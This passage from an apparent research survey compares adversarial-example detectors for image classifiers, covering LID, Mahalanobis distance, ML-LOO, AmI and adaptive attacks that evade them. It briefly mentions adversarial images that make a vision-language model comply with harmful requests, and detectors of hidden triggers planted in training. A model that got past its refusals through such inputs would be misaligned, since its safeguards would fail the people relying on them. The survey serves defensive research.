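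Mahalanobis distance held up best, though its AUROC also fell against DeepFool, both on CIFAR-10 and more sharply on SVHN, where it dropped from 0.957 to 0.722. The evidence for LID is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that their FGSM-trained detector still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other attacks, and took this as a sign that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. But Lee and colleagues' FGSM-trained LID detector scored only 0.558 against BIM on CIFAR-100, not far above chance.

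The two papers also report different scores for LID when training and test attacks match. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, LID scored 0.989 in Ma's tests and 0.822 in Lee's. Against FGSM, it scored lower in Ma's tests (0.824) than in Lee's (0.997). Ma's classifier was a 12-layer network with 84.6% accuracy, and Lee's was a 34-layer ResNet with 93.7%. The tests also used different attack software and different shares of the data for training. Any of these differences could have affected the scores, and the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

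The strength of the attack is another possible explanation. Lee's FGSM images on that ResNet had an average L-infinity perturbation of 0.25. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about 64 units out of 255, which anyone would notice. But networks often take rescaled pixels, and on such a scale 0.25 could be a much smaller change.

### The first shared sets

A shared dataset removes some of this variation. Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, released one of the earliest for a competition it ran at NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The development set contained 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Hamner, in *NIPS 2017*, lists three contests: causing any misclassification, causing a chosen misclassification, and building a classifier that resists both. Attackers would generally not know which classifier they faced, and the organisers planned to run every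 attack against every defence.

The 1,000 photographs are clean, so they standardise only the recipe's starting images. The competition did not include a detection contest. The set is convenient because it is small and its images are large, but a test that used only successful attacks would have fewer than 1,000 adversarial examples.

In *MetaAdvDet*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built datasets that contained the adversarial examples themselves. (This is a different Ma from the one behind LID.) They ran fifteen attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and called the results AdvMNIST, AdvCIFAR and AdvFashionMNIST. They repeated the attacks on two ResNets and a small network with four convolutional layers. They used one attack, L-BFGS, only for tuning.

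The number of examples varies widely by attack. Against the small network, NewtonFool produced 9,884 successful examples from the MNIST test digits, while SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, produced 245. AdvCIFAR contains JSMA examples for 9,807 of the 10,000 test images. A four-layer network is very unlikely to have classified that many CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so the dataset probably includes images that were misclassified before the attack, contrary to the first step of the recipe.

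The accompanying tests vary one thing at a time. The cross-adversary test uses nine attacks for training and five others for testing. The cross-domain test uses images of digits for training and images of clothing for testing, or the reverse. The cross-architecture test uses examples made against one network for training and examples made against another for testing. A fourth test uses attacks tailored to the detector. The attack groups are supposed to keep similar methods together, but Carlini-Wagner is in the training group and EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to much the same objective, is in the test group.

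In these tests, the detector adapts to one or five examples of each class before every trial, so the attacks are not quite unseen. Ma, Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a defender who meets a new attack will soon have a few examples of it but not thousands. They trained their own detector on many small tasks of this kind so that it could adapt quickly.

They reported F1, which combines precision and recall, with real images as the positive class. On a balanced test, labelling everything "real" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. In the cross-adversary test on AdvCIFAR, their detector scored 0.685 after one example per class, barely above that trivial rule, and 0.791 after five. On AdvMNIST, the corresponding scores were 0.987 and 0.993. A rival detector, NeuralFP, scored 0.698 on AdvCIFAR with one example, but its threshold was set to the best value for each trial,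 so it could hardly have scored below 0.667 even if it ranked the images poorly. As in Carlini and Wagner's study, a nearly perfect result on digits was a poor guide to performance on photographs.

### Eight detectors on the same attacks

By 2021 there were enough detectors with public code for a direct comparison. Aldahdooh and colleagues retested eight of them on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, with one victim classifier per dataset, and released their code so that others could add to it. The eight included Feinman's density and uncertainty method, LID, NSS, feature squeezing and MagNet. NSS uses statistics from image-quality research. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions before and after the image is smoothed or its number of colours is reduced. MagNet trains a network to reproduce clean images and flags any input that the network reproduces badly.

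Detection rates on MNIST depend heavily on the attack. In this table, the L1 size of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

| Attack on MNIST | MagNet | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity limit 32/255 | 100% | 81.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| PGD, L-infinity limit 32/255 | 100% | 79.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| PGD, L1 limit 10 | 5.0% | 77.7% | 65.3% | 97.8% |
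| PGD, L1 limit 15 | 51.5% | 73.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% |
| PGD, L1 limit 20 | 94.6% | 66.0% | 98.1% | 88.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 40.6% | 64.4% | 2.5% | 98.4% |
| DeepFool | 97.0% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0% | 5.3% |

MagNet flags every FGSM image but only 5% of the images from the weakest L1 attack, PGD with a limit of 10, probably because that attack changes the image much less in total. If FGSM moves all 784 pixels of a digit by 32/255, the changes add up to about 98, nearly ten times the PGD limit. MagNet flags images that it reproduces badly, and a small total change hardly affects how well it reproduces them. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only MagNet's detector, so these results don't cover its second part, which tries to repair the images that get through.

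Stronger attacks are easier for some methods to detect and harder for others. As the L1 limit rises from 10 to 20, MagNet's detection rate rises from 5% to 95%, while the rates for LID and feature squeezing fall. A method's average detection rate therefore depends on which attacks are included. MagNet averages 78.7% over the nineteen MNIST settings, ten of which it detects perfectly, but 52.7% over the six PGD settings with L1 or L2 limits.

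The false positive rates are also too different for a fair ranking. The researchers set feature squeezing to 5% and two detectors called DNR and SFAD, which train extra classifiers on the network's inner layers, to 10%. They set MagNet to 1% on MNIST and 5% elsewhere, but its measured rate never exceeded 0.9%. On CIFAR-10, a detector called NIC, which checks whether the network's layers behave as they do on clean images, had the best average detection rate against white-box attacks, 78.7%, with a false positive rate of 10.1%. MagNet's average detection rate was 10.1%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. It is unknown how NIC would do at a false positive rate of 0.8%, or MagNet at 10%.

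The detectors also used different data. The researchers retrained LID and Feinman's method for each attack on 70% of the images, then tested them against the same attack on the other 30%. NSS trained on PGD alone, and the other five methods used only clean images. LID had therefore already trained on PGD when it scored 79.0% against that attack on MNIST, while feature squeezing scored 99.2% using only clean images.

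LID lost that advantage when the attacker used a different network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, had already reported that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against examples made for another model. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran a similar test with a substitute network almost identical to the victim. On CIFAR-10, LID's detection rate against BIM at 8/255 fell from 88.1% to 3.8%, and Feinman's method fell from 84.5% to 2.7%. On MNIST, LID's rate against BIM at 32/255 fell only from 80.1% to 74.2%. The two studies' results therefore agree on CIFAR-10 but differ on MNIST, perhaps because they used different networks and settings.

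NIC did suspiciously well on Tiny-ImageNet, where most of the detectors did worst. It caught 100% of the examples from every white-box and black-box attack, but averaged only 58.2% against black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. NIC may really work better on the larger network used for Tiny-ImageNet. Given the problem with MNIST's blank borders, though, it would be worth checking whether the clean and attacked images differed in some way unrelated to the attacks.

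### Detection papers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use newer victim classifiers but keep much of the standard recipe. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares its detector with MagNet, feature squeezing, Mahalanobis distance and MetaAdvDet, all from 2017 to 2019, and with two methods from 2023 and 2024. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s, for MNIST and a standard pretrained network for full ImageNet. *NCCR* (2025) trains a separate detector on each of three attacks and another on all three together. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the victim classifier and instead computes 51 statistics from the image, such as how much fine detail it contains.

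| Paper | Images | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *NCCR* | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | FGSM, PGD, JSMA |
| Yang and colleagues | 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial per attack | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet photographs |
| *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* | CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack |
| *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, all under L2 |
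| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | CIFAR-10 | several, including PGD |
| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | CIFAR-10, STL-10, Tiny-ImageNet | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, MI-FGSM, Flow, AutoAttack |

In this small, non-random sample of six papers, all use PGD, five use CIFAR-10, and at least four use plain FGSM, which Carlini and Wagner had advised treating as a first check at most. Few of the images are large, which matters because scores against at least one attack, AutoAttack, change with image size.

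Tests on attacks the detector wasn't trained on seem to have become more common. *Response Profiles* trained its detector on PGD and tested it on the other four attacks, with the best results mostly against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fairly easy test for a detector trained on PGD, since two of its four components are versions of PGD. *NCCR* tested transfer between less similar attacks, from JSMA, which makes a few large changes, to PGD, which makes many small ones. In one of its ImageNet set-ups, a detector trained on JSMA had an AUROC of 0.964 against PGD, compared with 0.983 for one trained on PGD.

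In *FeatureLens*, a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images had an AUROC of 0.992 on DAmageNet but an accuracy of only 86.2%. It ranked the adversarial images above the clean ones almost perfectly, but the threshold it had learned from Carlini-Wagner images was wrong for DAmageNet.

Yang and colleagues describe no control images with noise. This matters more for their method than for most because camera noise also adds fine detail to a photograph, and their tests do not show whether it would set off the detector. They write that DAmageNet was for testing only, yet report results for detectors trained on it.

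The clearest change is that the attacked models now include vision-language models, which are trained on pictures together with text. Those in *Response Profiles* are CLIP models, which can classify a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best, so the old recipe works unchanged. Other vision-language models reply in sentences. Researchers who attack them often start from the NIPS 2017 photographs, so they still don't need to choose their own, but the original labels are no longer enough to determine whether an attack has worked. The researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong reply, and that decision affects which images stay in the test set.

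Yang and colleagues tried their detector on one such attack, which alters a picture so that the model complies with a harmful request it should refuse. They used 500 clean and 500 altered images at each of four strengths and trained on 80% of them. Accuracy rose from 86.8% at a limit of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit. Each figure is based on only about 200 test images.

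## Testing detectors that use feature attribution

An attack that barely alters a photograph can completely change which pixels the classifier's decision depends on. Several groups have therefore built detectors that use feature attributions instead of pixels or layer outputs. They have tested these detectors mostly on the usual attacked digits and photographs, and the main additions are faces and adversarial patches.

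### Why a small change can redraw the map

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses geometry to explain why the gradient of a ReLU network can jump even though the output changes gradually as the image changes. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so the network's output, plotted against its input, is a surface of flat facets that meet at folds. The gradient is constant on each facet and jumps at each fold.

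A small change to the input can shift the attribution from one pixel to another without changing the output. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two pixel values, which it can compute with a single ReLU unit. If the pixels are 0.51 and 0.50, the output is 0.51 and the gradient attributes it entirely to the first pixel. If each pixel changes by 0.01, to 0.50 and 0.51, the output is still 0.51, but the gradient now attributes it entirely to the second pixel.

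An attack that moves an image into another class will probably cross some folds, so a disturbed attribution map is a plausible sign of an attack. But random noise could have moved the pixels in the example in the same way, so noisy controls are especially important for testing these detectors.

### ML-LOO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, measured how widely the attribution scores of an image are spread. (This is a different Yang from the one behind FeatureLens.) LOO stands for leave-one-out, the attribution method they used, and ML for multi-layer. The basic version works as follows:

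1. Run the classifier on the image and note the predicted class and its probability.
2. Set one feature to zero, run the classifier again, and record how far the probability of that class falls. This is the feature's score.
3. Restore the feature and repeat for every other one.
4. Compute the interquartile range of the scores, which is the width of the middle half when they are put in order.
5. Flag the image if the range exceeds a threshold.

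Suppose an image has eight features. The classifier gives the clean version a 0.95 probability of being a cat and the adversarial version a 0.60 probability of being a dog.

| Feature set to zero | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: new probability of "cat" | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Clean: score | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
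| Adversarial: new probability of "dog" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial: score | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The middle half of the clean scores runs from 0 to 0.02, a width of 0.02, while the middle half of the adversarial scores runs from −0.15 to 0.20, a width of 0.35. Any threshold between 0.02 and 0.35 on this width separates the images. The method is slow because it runs the classifier once for each feature. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

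The basic version can miss an attack that pushes an image so far into the wrong class that the probability of that class is almost 1. Removing one feature then barely lowers the probability, so the scores cluster near zero, as they do for a clean image. Yang and colleagues therefore made the same calculation for units in the network's middle layers, where they expected some uncertainty to remain. They combined the spreads of the scores with logistic regression, so the full detector needs adversarial examples to train on.

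They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with six attacks. For each attack, they made 2,000 adversarial examples from correctly classified test images, then used half for training and half for testing, along with the clean originals. There were no noisy controls. On MNIST, the AUROC was 1.000 for every attack. The results on photographs look almost as good until the false positive rate is held to 1%:

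| Images and classifier | Attack | ML-LOO: AUROC | ML-LOO: detected at 1% false positives | Mahalanobis: detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 0.999 | 96% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 86% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.977 | 33% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | JSMA | 0.964 | 12% | 41% |
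| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 7% | 0% |

These detection rates are unstable because, with 1,000 clean test images, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten highest-scoring ones. Even so, the results depend heavily on the network. ML-LOO was clearly the best detector on the ResNet, but on the DenseNet, which has denser connections between layers, Mahalanobis distance often caught more attacks at this false positive rate.

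### Attacks of mixed confidence

The same paper includes a harder test, prompted by earlier findings that LID fails when the confidence of the adversarial examples varies. For each Carlini-Wagner image, the researchers picked the attack's confidence setting at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. For each PGD image, they picked an epsilon from 1/255 to 8/255. They trained the detectors on these mixtures and tested them on mixed, low-confidence and high-confidence attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

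| Test images | ML-LOO: AUROC | ML-LOO: detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed | 0.840 | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% |
| PGD, low confidence | 0.767 | 9% |
| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 60% |
| PGD, high confidence | 0.996 | 89% |

ML-LOO did much better here than the other detectors. On the mixed Carlini-Wagner attack, LID had an AUROC of 0.649 and Mahalanobis distance 0.640. But ML-LOO's AUROC still fell sharply. The low-confidence images appear to be the same as those in the main test, because Feinman's density and uncertainty detector has identical scores on both. If so, ML-LOO's AUROC on them fell from 0.995 to 0.711 only because its training examples had a wider range of confidence. A defender cannot choose the confidence of an attacker's examples, so the lower figure is more realistic.

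When trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on other attacks, ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.992 against DeepFool and 0.994 against Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's predicted labels. Both attacks, like Carlini-Wagner, search for small L2 changes. Against FGSM, the AUROC was 0.796, and the detection rate at 1% false positives was 4%, compared with 82% for a detector trained on FGSM. Yang and colleagues concluded that their method transfers between attacks, but these results support that only for DeepFool and Boundary Attack.

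The ML-LOO paper does not include an attack tailored to ML-LOO, although it criticises an earlier detector, a neural network trained on attribution maps, because an attacker could fool it and the classifier together. The same objection probably applies to ML-LOO, because its score also has a usable gradient almost everywhere.

### Masking the pixels that matter most

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) removed the pixels with the highest attribution scores and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed, rather than measuring the scores directly. They hypothesized that the classification of an adversarial image depends on a few influential pixels, while a clean image has plenty of other evidence for its class.

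They scored the pixels with integrated gradients, a method that starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and moves in a straight line to the real image x. The score of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂_i M(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where M is the classifier's output and ∂_i is its gradient with respect to pixel i. In other words, the method averages the pixel's gradient over all the images between black and the real one, then multiplies by how much the pixel changed. The detector turns the top-scoring pixels back to their baseline value, a few more at a time, until the label changes. If that happens early, the image is suspect.

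The test data were MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and a third set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with adversarial patches. A patch is a small, conspicuous picture that makes the classifier ignore the rest of the scene. The paper calls these attacks physically realisable because an attacker could print a patch as a sticker, but here the group added the patches to existing photographs. The banana patch made the classifier label 347 of the 1,000 photographs "banana". The toaster patch worked on 376 and the baseball patch on 747. The detection rates cover only these successful attacks.

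| Images | MNIST: label changed after masking the top 20% | ImageNet: label changed after masking the top 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71% to 76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| Patches | not tested | 98.1% to 99.7% |

The first row gives the false positive rates. The setting that caught nearly every patch also flagged a third of the clean photographs. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels changed the label of 18% of the clean photographs. At these settings the method would reject far too many clean photographs, although the hypothesis about influential pixels may well be right, since the gap between clean and attacked images is wide.

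The patch test also lacks an equivalent of the noisy control. The classification of a photograph might depend on a few pixels because it contains a harmless sticker, or because its true subject is a small object in the corner. Without such images, it is hard to know whether the method detects adversarial patches or any image whose classification depends on a small area.

### A face-recognition detector and its re-evaluation

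In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that a face classifier should recognise people by their eyes, nose and mouth. Their detector, AmI, attributes the decisions of VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, to units inside the network instead of to pixels.

To find the units that respond to noses, the researchers pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which units changed a lot. They then pasted the same nose onto other faces and noted which units changed little. Units that met both conditions became "witnesses" for the nose. Ten images per face part were enough, and people labelled the parts by hand. AmI then makes a copy of the network in which the witnesses have more influence and most other highly active units have less. If the original and the copy predict different identities, AmI flags the image.

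The tests used 100 adversarial examples for each of seven kinds of attack, including patches and adversarial spectacles, with two choices of target for the targeted attacks. AmI caught 94% of these examples on average. It wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean faces from the VGG Face dataset and 8.97% of 1,000 faces from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity photographs. Feature squeezing, the comparison method, caught 55% of the adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 23% of the clean VGG faces.

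A few months later, Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, answered that question with a one-word abstract, "No." The original paper did not state how much an attacker could change an image, so Carlini asked AmI's developers, who gave an L-infinity limit of 0.01. He then picked a random wrong identity, attacked the original network while ignoring the detector, and checked whether AmI accepted the result. If it didn't, he tried again. This worked for every image, with a median of 25 attempts, so he reported a detection rate of 0%.

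The 94% and the 0% are consistent because they measure different things. Tao's group measured how often AmI catches a single adversarial example, while Carlini measured whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts means that AmI still rejected about 97% of them. Security depends more on whether a persistent attacker succeeds, unless the system locks people out after a few rejections. Carlini's attack is also not quite an unaware one, because it uses the detector's verdicts to decide when to stop.

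Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, defended AmI, arguing that Carlini had considered only missed attacks and that another setting would catch his examples. A later version, by Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, contains the figures that undermine this defence. The setting is β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses. The original paper gives it as 60, but Ma and Ye could match the published detection rates only by choosing a different β for each attack:

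| Attack | Published | Reproduced with β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Spectacles, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Spectacles, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

AmI multiplies a witness's output v by 1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min)/(βσ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' outputs. An output two standard deviations above the minimum is multiplied by 1.18 when β is 60, 1.37 when β is 8 and 1.48 when β is 5. Lowering β therefore makes the second network differ more from the first, and their predictions differ more often on clean faces too.

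When Ma and Ye ran Carlini's attack, three examples evaded AmI at β = 60. AmI caught all three at β = 5, but it also flagged 92% (4,948 of 5,385) of the attacked images that the classifier still got right. These were failed attacks, so the rate for untouched faces could be lower. Ma and Ye found that AmI's verdicts changed with the operating system and software framework, but they compared only a handful of images.

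### Attacks on the classifier and the map together

Jha's group argued that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and its attribution map at once, and wrote that existing attacks could not do this. But a few months earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, had published an attack designed for exactly that purpose. It searches for an image x that minimises

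ℓ_prd(f(x), c_t) + λ · ℓ_int(g(x; f), m_t)

while staying within epsilon of the original. The first term is small when the classifier f assigns x to the attacker's chosen class c_t. The second is the squared difference between the attribution map g(x; f) and a map m_t that the attacker wants, such as the map of the clean image. The constant λ balances the two.

This search is difficult with gradient maps, for the reason given in the two-pixel example. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant on each facet, so a tiny change to the image doesn't show how to improve the map. Zhang and colleagues got around this by replacing the ReLU's abrupt step with a smooth curve when they computed the attack. They report success against four types of attribution method, with maps that closely resembled those of the clean images. They attribute this to the map only partly describing what the classifier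 does, which leaves an attacker room to fool the classifier and control the map at the same time.

Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes a version that needs no gradients from the target. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) confines the attack to one category of object and reports an average fooling ratio of 0.74. An attacker may also compromise the classifier itself. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes training a network to produce misleading maps, such as ones that highlight the edges of the picture.

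These results don't prove that a joint attack would defeat ML-LOO. The attacks often fail to transfer from one attribution method to another, and leave-one-out was not among the four methods that Zhang's group chose. The papers also usually measure success by comparing the adversarial map with the clean one, for example by dividing the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either. A deployed detector has no clean original to compare with, and ML-LOO uses only the spread of the attribution scores.

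A dataset that could settle the matter would need several versions of each photograph:

| Version | Classifier's answer | Attribution map | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | right | normal | pass |
| Noisy control | right | may change | pass |
| Ordinary adversarial example | wrong | usually disturbed | flag |
| Joint attack on classifier and map | wrong | close to the clean map | flag |
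| Attack on the map alone | right | disturbed | pass |

The tests of ML-LOO and of Jha's method contain only the clean images and ordinary adversarial examples. The images in the last row matter because an attacker could use them to trigger false alarms until the operator turns the detector off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites methods for making such images, which greatly change the attribution map but barely change the prediction. The dataset would also need to include the classifier, the clean maps, the exact attribution settings and a separate set of joint attacks for each attribution method.

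### Attribution to trusted examples

Some detectors still use pixel and feature attributions. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies feature attribution to network traffic from internet-connected devices. It scores each property of a malicious traffic sample with SHAP, a method based on how game theory divides a payoff among players. A second model then uses the scores to separate clean samples from adversarial ones. But in the FeatureLens paper, Yang and colleagues object that such explanations depend too heavily on the neural network's structure and gradients, and on noise.

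*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a detector that works without maps. It tests whether the classifier handles a new image in the same way as images the defender already trusts. The detector makes many small random changes to the network's weights (2,000 in the main image experiments) and, after each one, records the loss on the new image and on every trusted image. The losses should rise and fall together if the network recognises a new aeroplane by the same features as the trusted aeroplanes, and should be less correlated if an adversarial perturbation caused the answer.

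The AUROCs quoted earlier, 0.982 against PGD and 0.880 against FGSM, come from a version of the detector that processes all the test images at once, so it can use similarities among the attacked images as well as their distance from the trusted ones. Most deployed systems would have to process images one at a time. The paper also tests a version that does this, but does not report its results against PGD or FGSM. Against hidden triggers planted during training, the paper's main subject, that version did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than the one that processes all the images together.

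The paper calls its evidence on adversarial examples preliminary, and it includes no attack tailored to the detector. Joint attacks aimed at pixel maps would not work directly against this detector, but an attacker could try to make the losses correlate. The detector is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per small image on a high-end processor. Using 250 weight changes instead of 2,000 would cut this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy on planted triggers.

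### No answer key for attributions

None of these tests includes correct attributions to compare against. The researchers infer that an attribution method works if it helps to tell clean images from adversarial ones. But a detector can pass such a test with wrong attribution maps, provided they are wrong in different ways for clean and adversarial images.

An answer key would first need a definition of "correct", because two methods can give the same pixel different scores and each be right by its own definition. In the two-pixel example, with values of 0.51 and 0.50, leave-one-out gives the first pixel only 0.01, because the second pixel can almost replace it. Integrated gradients gives it 0.51, the whole output.

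The hand-labelled face parts in Tao and colleagues' work come closest to showing which features a network used, but they only record where parts such as the nose are. Patches offer a better starting point. If adding a patch changes the label to "toaster", the patch caused the change, and its position is known. Jha and colleagues observed that most high-scoring pixels lay inside the patch, and researchers could use their 1,470 successful attacks to measure how often each attribution method finds the patch. This would not work for FGSM or PGD, which can alter nearly every pixel, leaving no single region to find.

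## Fixed test sets and attacks tailored to the detector

Most of the detection scores described so far were measured on attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Since 2020, researchers have argued more openly about how useful such scores are.

The case for fixed tests is largely practical. They take little compute, are easy to repeat, and allow detectors to be compared directly on the same images. They also resemble some real attacks, since an attacker who runs a public attack library with its default settings will produce much the same images as the researchers did. A detector that catches those images is useful even if a specialist could evade it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, complained that after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples it was often unclear which defences worked, and they wanted a standard test to show this.

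The first argument against fixed test sets is that attackers choose their own attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the images from nine attacks and none from a tenth has an average detection rate of 89%, but anyone who tries all ten will evade it. Stored adversarial images are also tied to the classifier they were made to fool. Rerunning the same attack on each new classifier fixes that, but the attack is still not designed to evade the detector.

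### Thirteen defences that had already faced tailored attacks

By 2020, most researchers accepted the need for tailored attacks, at least in principle. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading machine learning conferences, attacked each one afresh, and got past all of them. Five of the thirteen could reject inputs:

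| What the detector checks | Data | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whether random noise shifts the class scores | CIFAR-10 | detection fell from 71.4% to 0% |
| Whether the class probabilities are typical of the predicted class | CIFAR-10, MNIST | every attack worked on CIFAR-10; on MNIST, each worked about 90% of the time |
| Whether the transcript of the first part of a recording matches the full transcript | speech | every attack worked |
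| Whether a second model, trained to resist attacks, recognises the predicted class | CIFAR-10 | accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, at 5% false positives |
| Whether the prediction survives noise, and how many steps an attack needs to change it | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no attacks detected |

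The first detector in the table, by Roth and colleagues, shows why standard attacks can make detection look easy. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier puts in the wrong class with unusually high confidence, while Carlini-Wagner images usually lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise restores the original class. The detector's score rises in both cases, so a test set containing both attacks would make it look effective against very different threats, but an adversarial image need not have either property. Tramèr and colleagues designed adversarial images to have class scores like those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and the detection rate dropped to 17%, or 10% for a more elaborate version of the detector. It dropped to zero when they also allowed for the detector's random noise.

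The developers of these detectors had mostly tried tailored attacks, which failed for mundane reasons. Hu and colleagues tested their detector, the last in the table, with an attack that optimized for four goals at once, and their version of PGD left out a standard step. The speech detector had survived even when the attacker could distort the recording without limit. This should have been taken as a sign that the attack was flawed, since an attacker with no limit can always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the recording with noise. A corrected attack needed a median distortion of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 with no detector.

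Only the fourth detector kept much of its accuracy, and one version of it still did worse than ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected this detector to withstand attack. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding restarts lowered its accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that unaware attacks are useful as a sanity check and belong in an appendix. They also wrote that tailored attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. If so, their side of the dispute has a serious problem, because a tailored test is only as good as the person who designs the attack, usually the detector's developer. Two detectors that have each survived a different attack also cannot be ranked fairly.

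### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector can be turned into a good classifier. This makes it possible to judge a detection claim without running an attack.

Call a detector robust on an image at distance epsilon if it accepts the clean image and the system labels it correctly, and if every altered version within epsilon is either rejected or labelled correctly. Tramèr's classifier uses this detector but must always give an answer:

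1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, give the label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within half of epsilon for one that it accepts, and give that image's label.

Suppose epsilon is 8/255 and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat by at most 4/255. If the detector rejects the altered photograph, the search covers every image within 4/255 of it. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is in that range. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 from the altered photograph, and so at most 8/255 from the original. Within that distance of the original, the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the answer must be "cat". A detector robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier robust at 4/255.

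This classifier is far too slow to use. In a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values within 4/255 of its original value, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. When the detector is a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an acceptable image.

Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can also correct half as many. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, since two errors never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the valid message that differs in the fewest digits.

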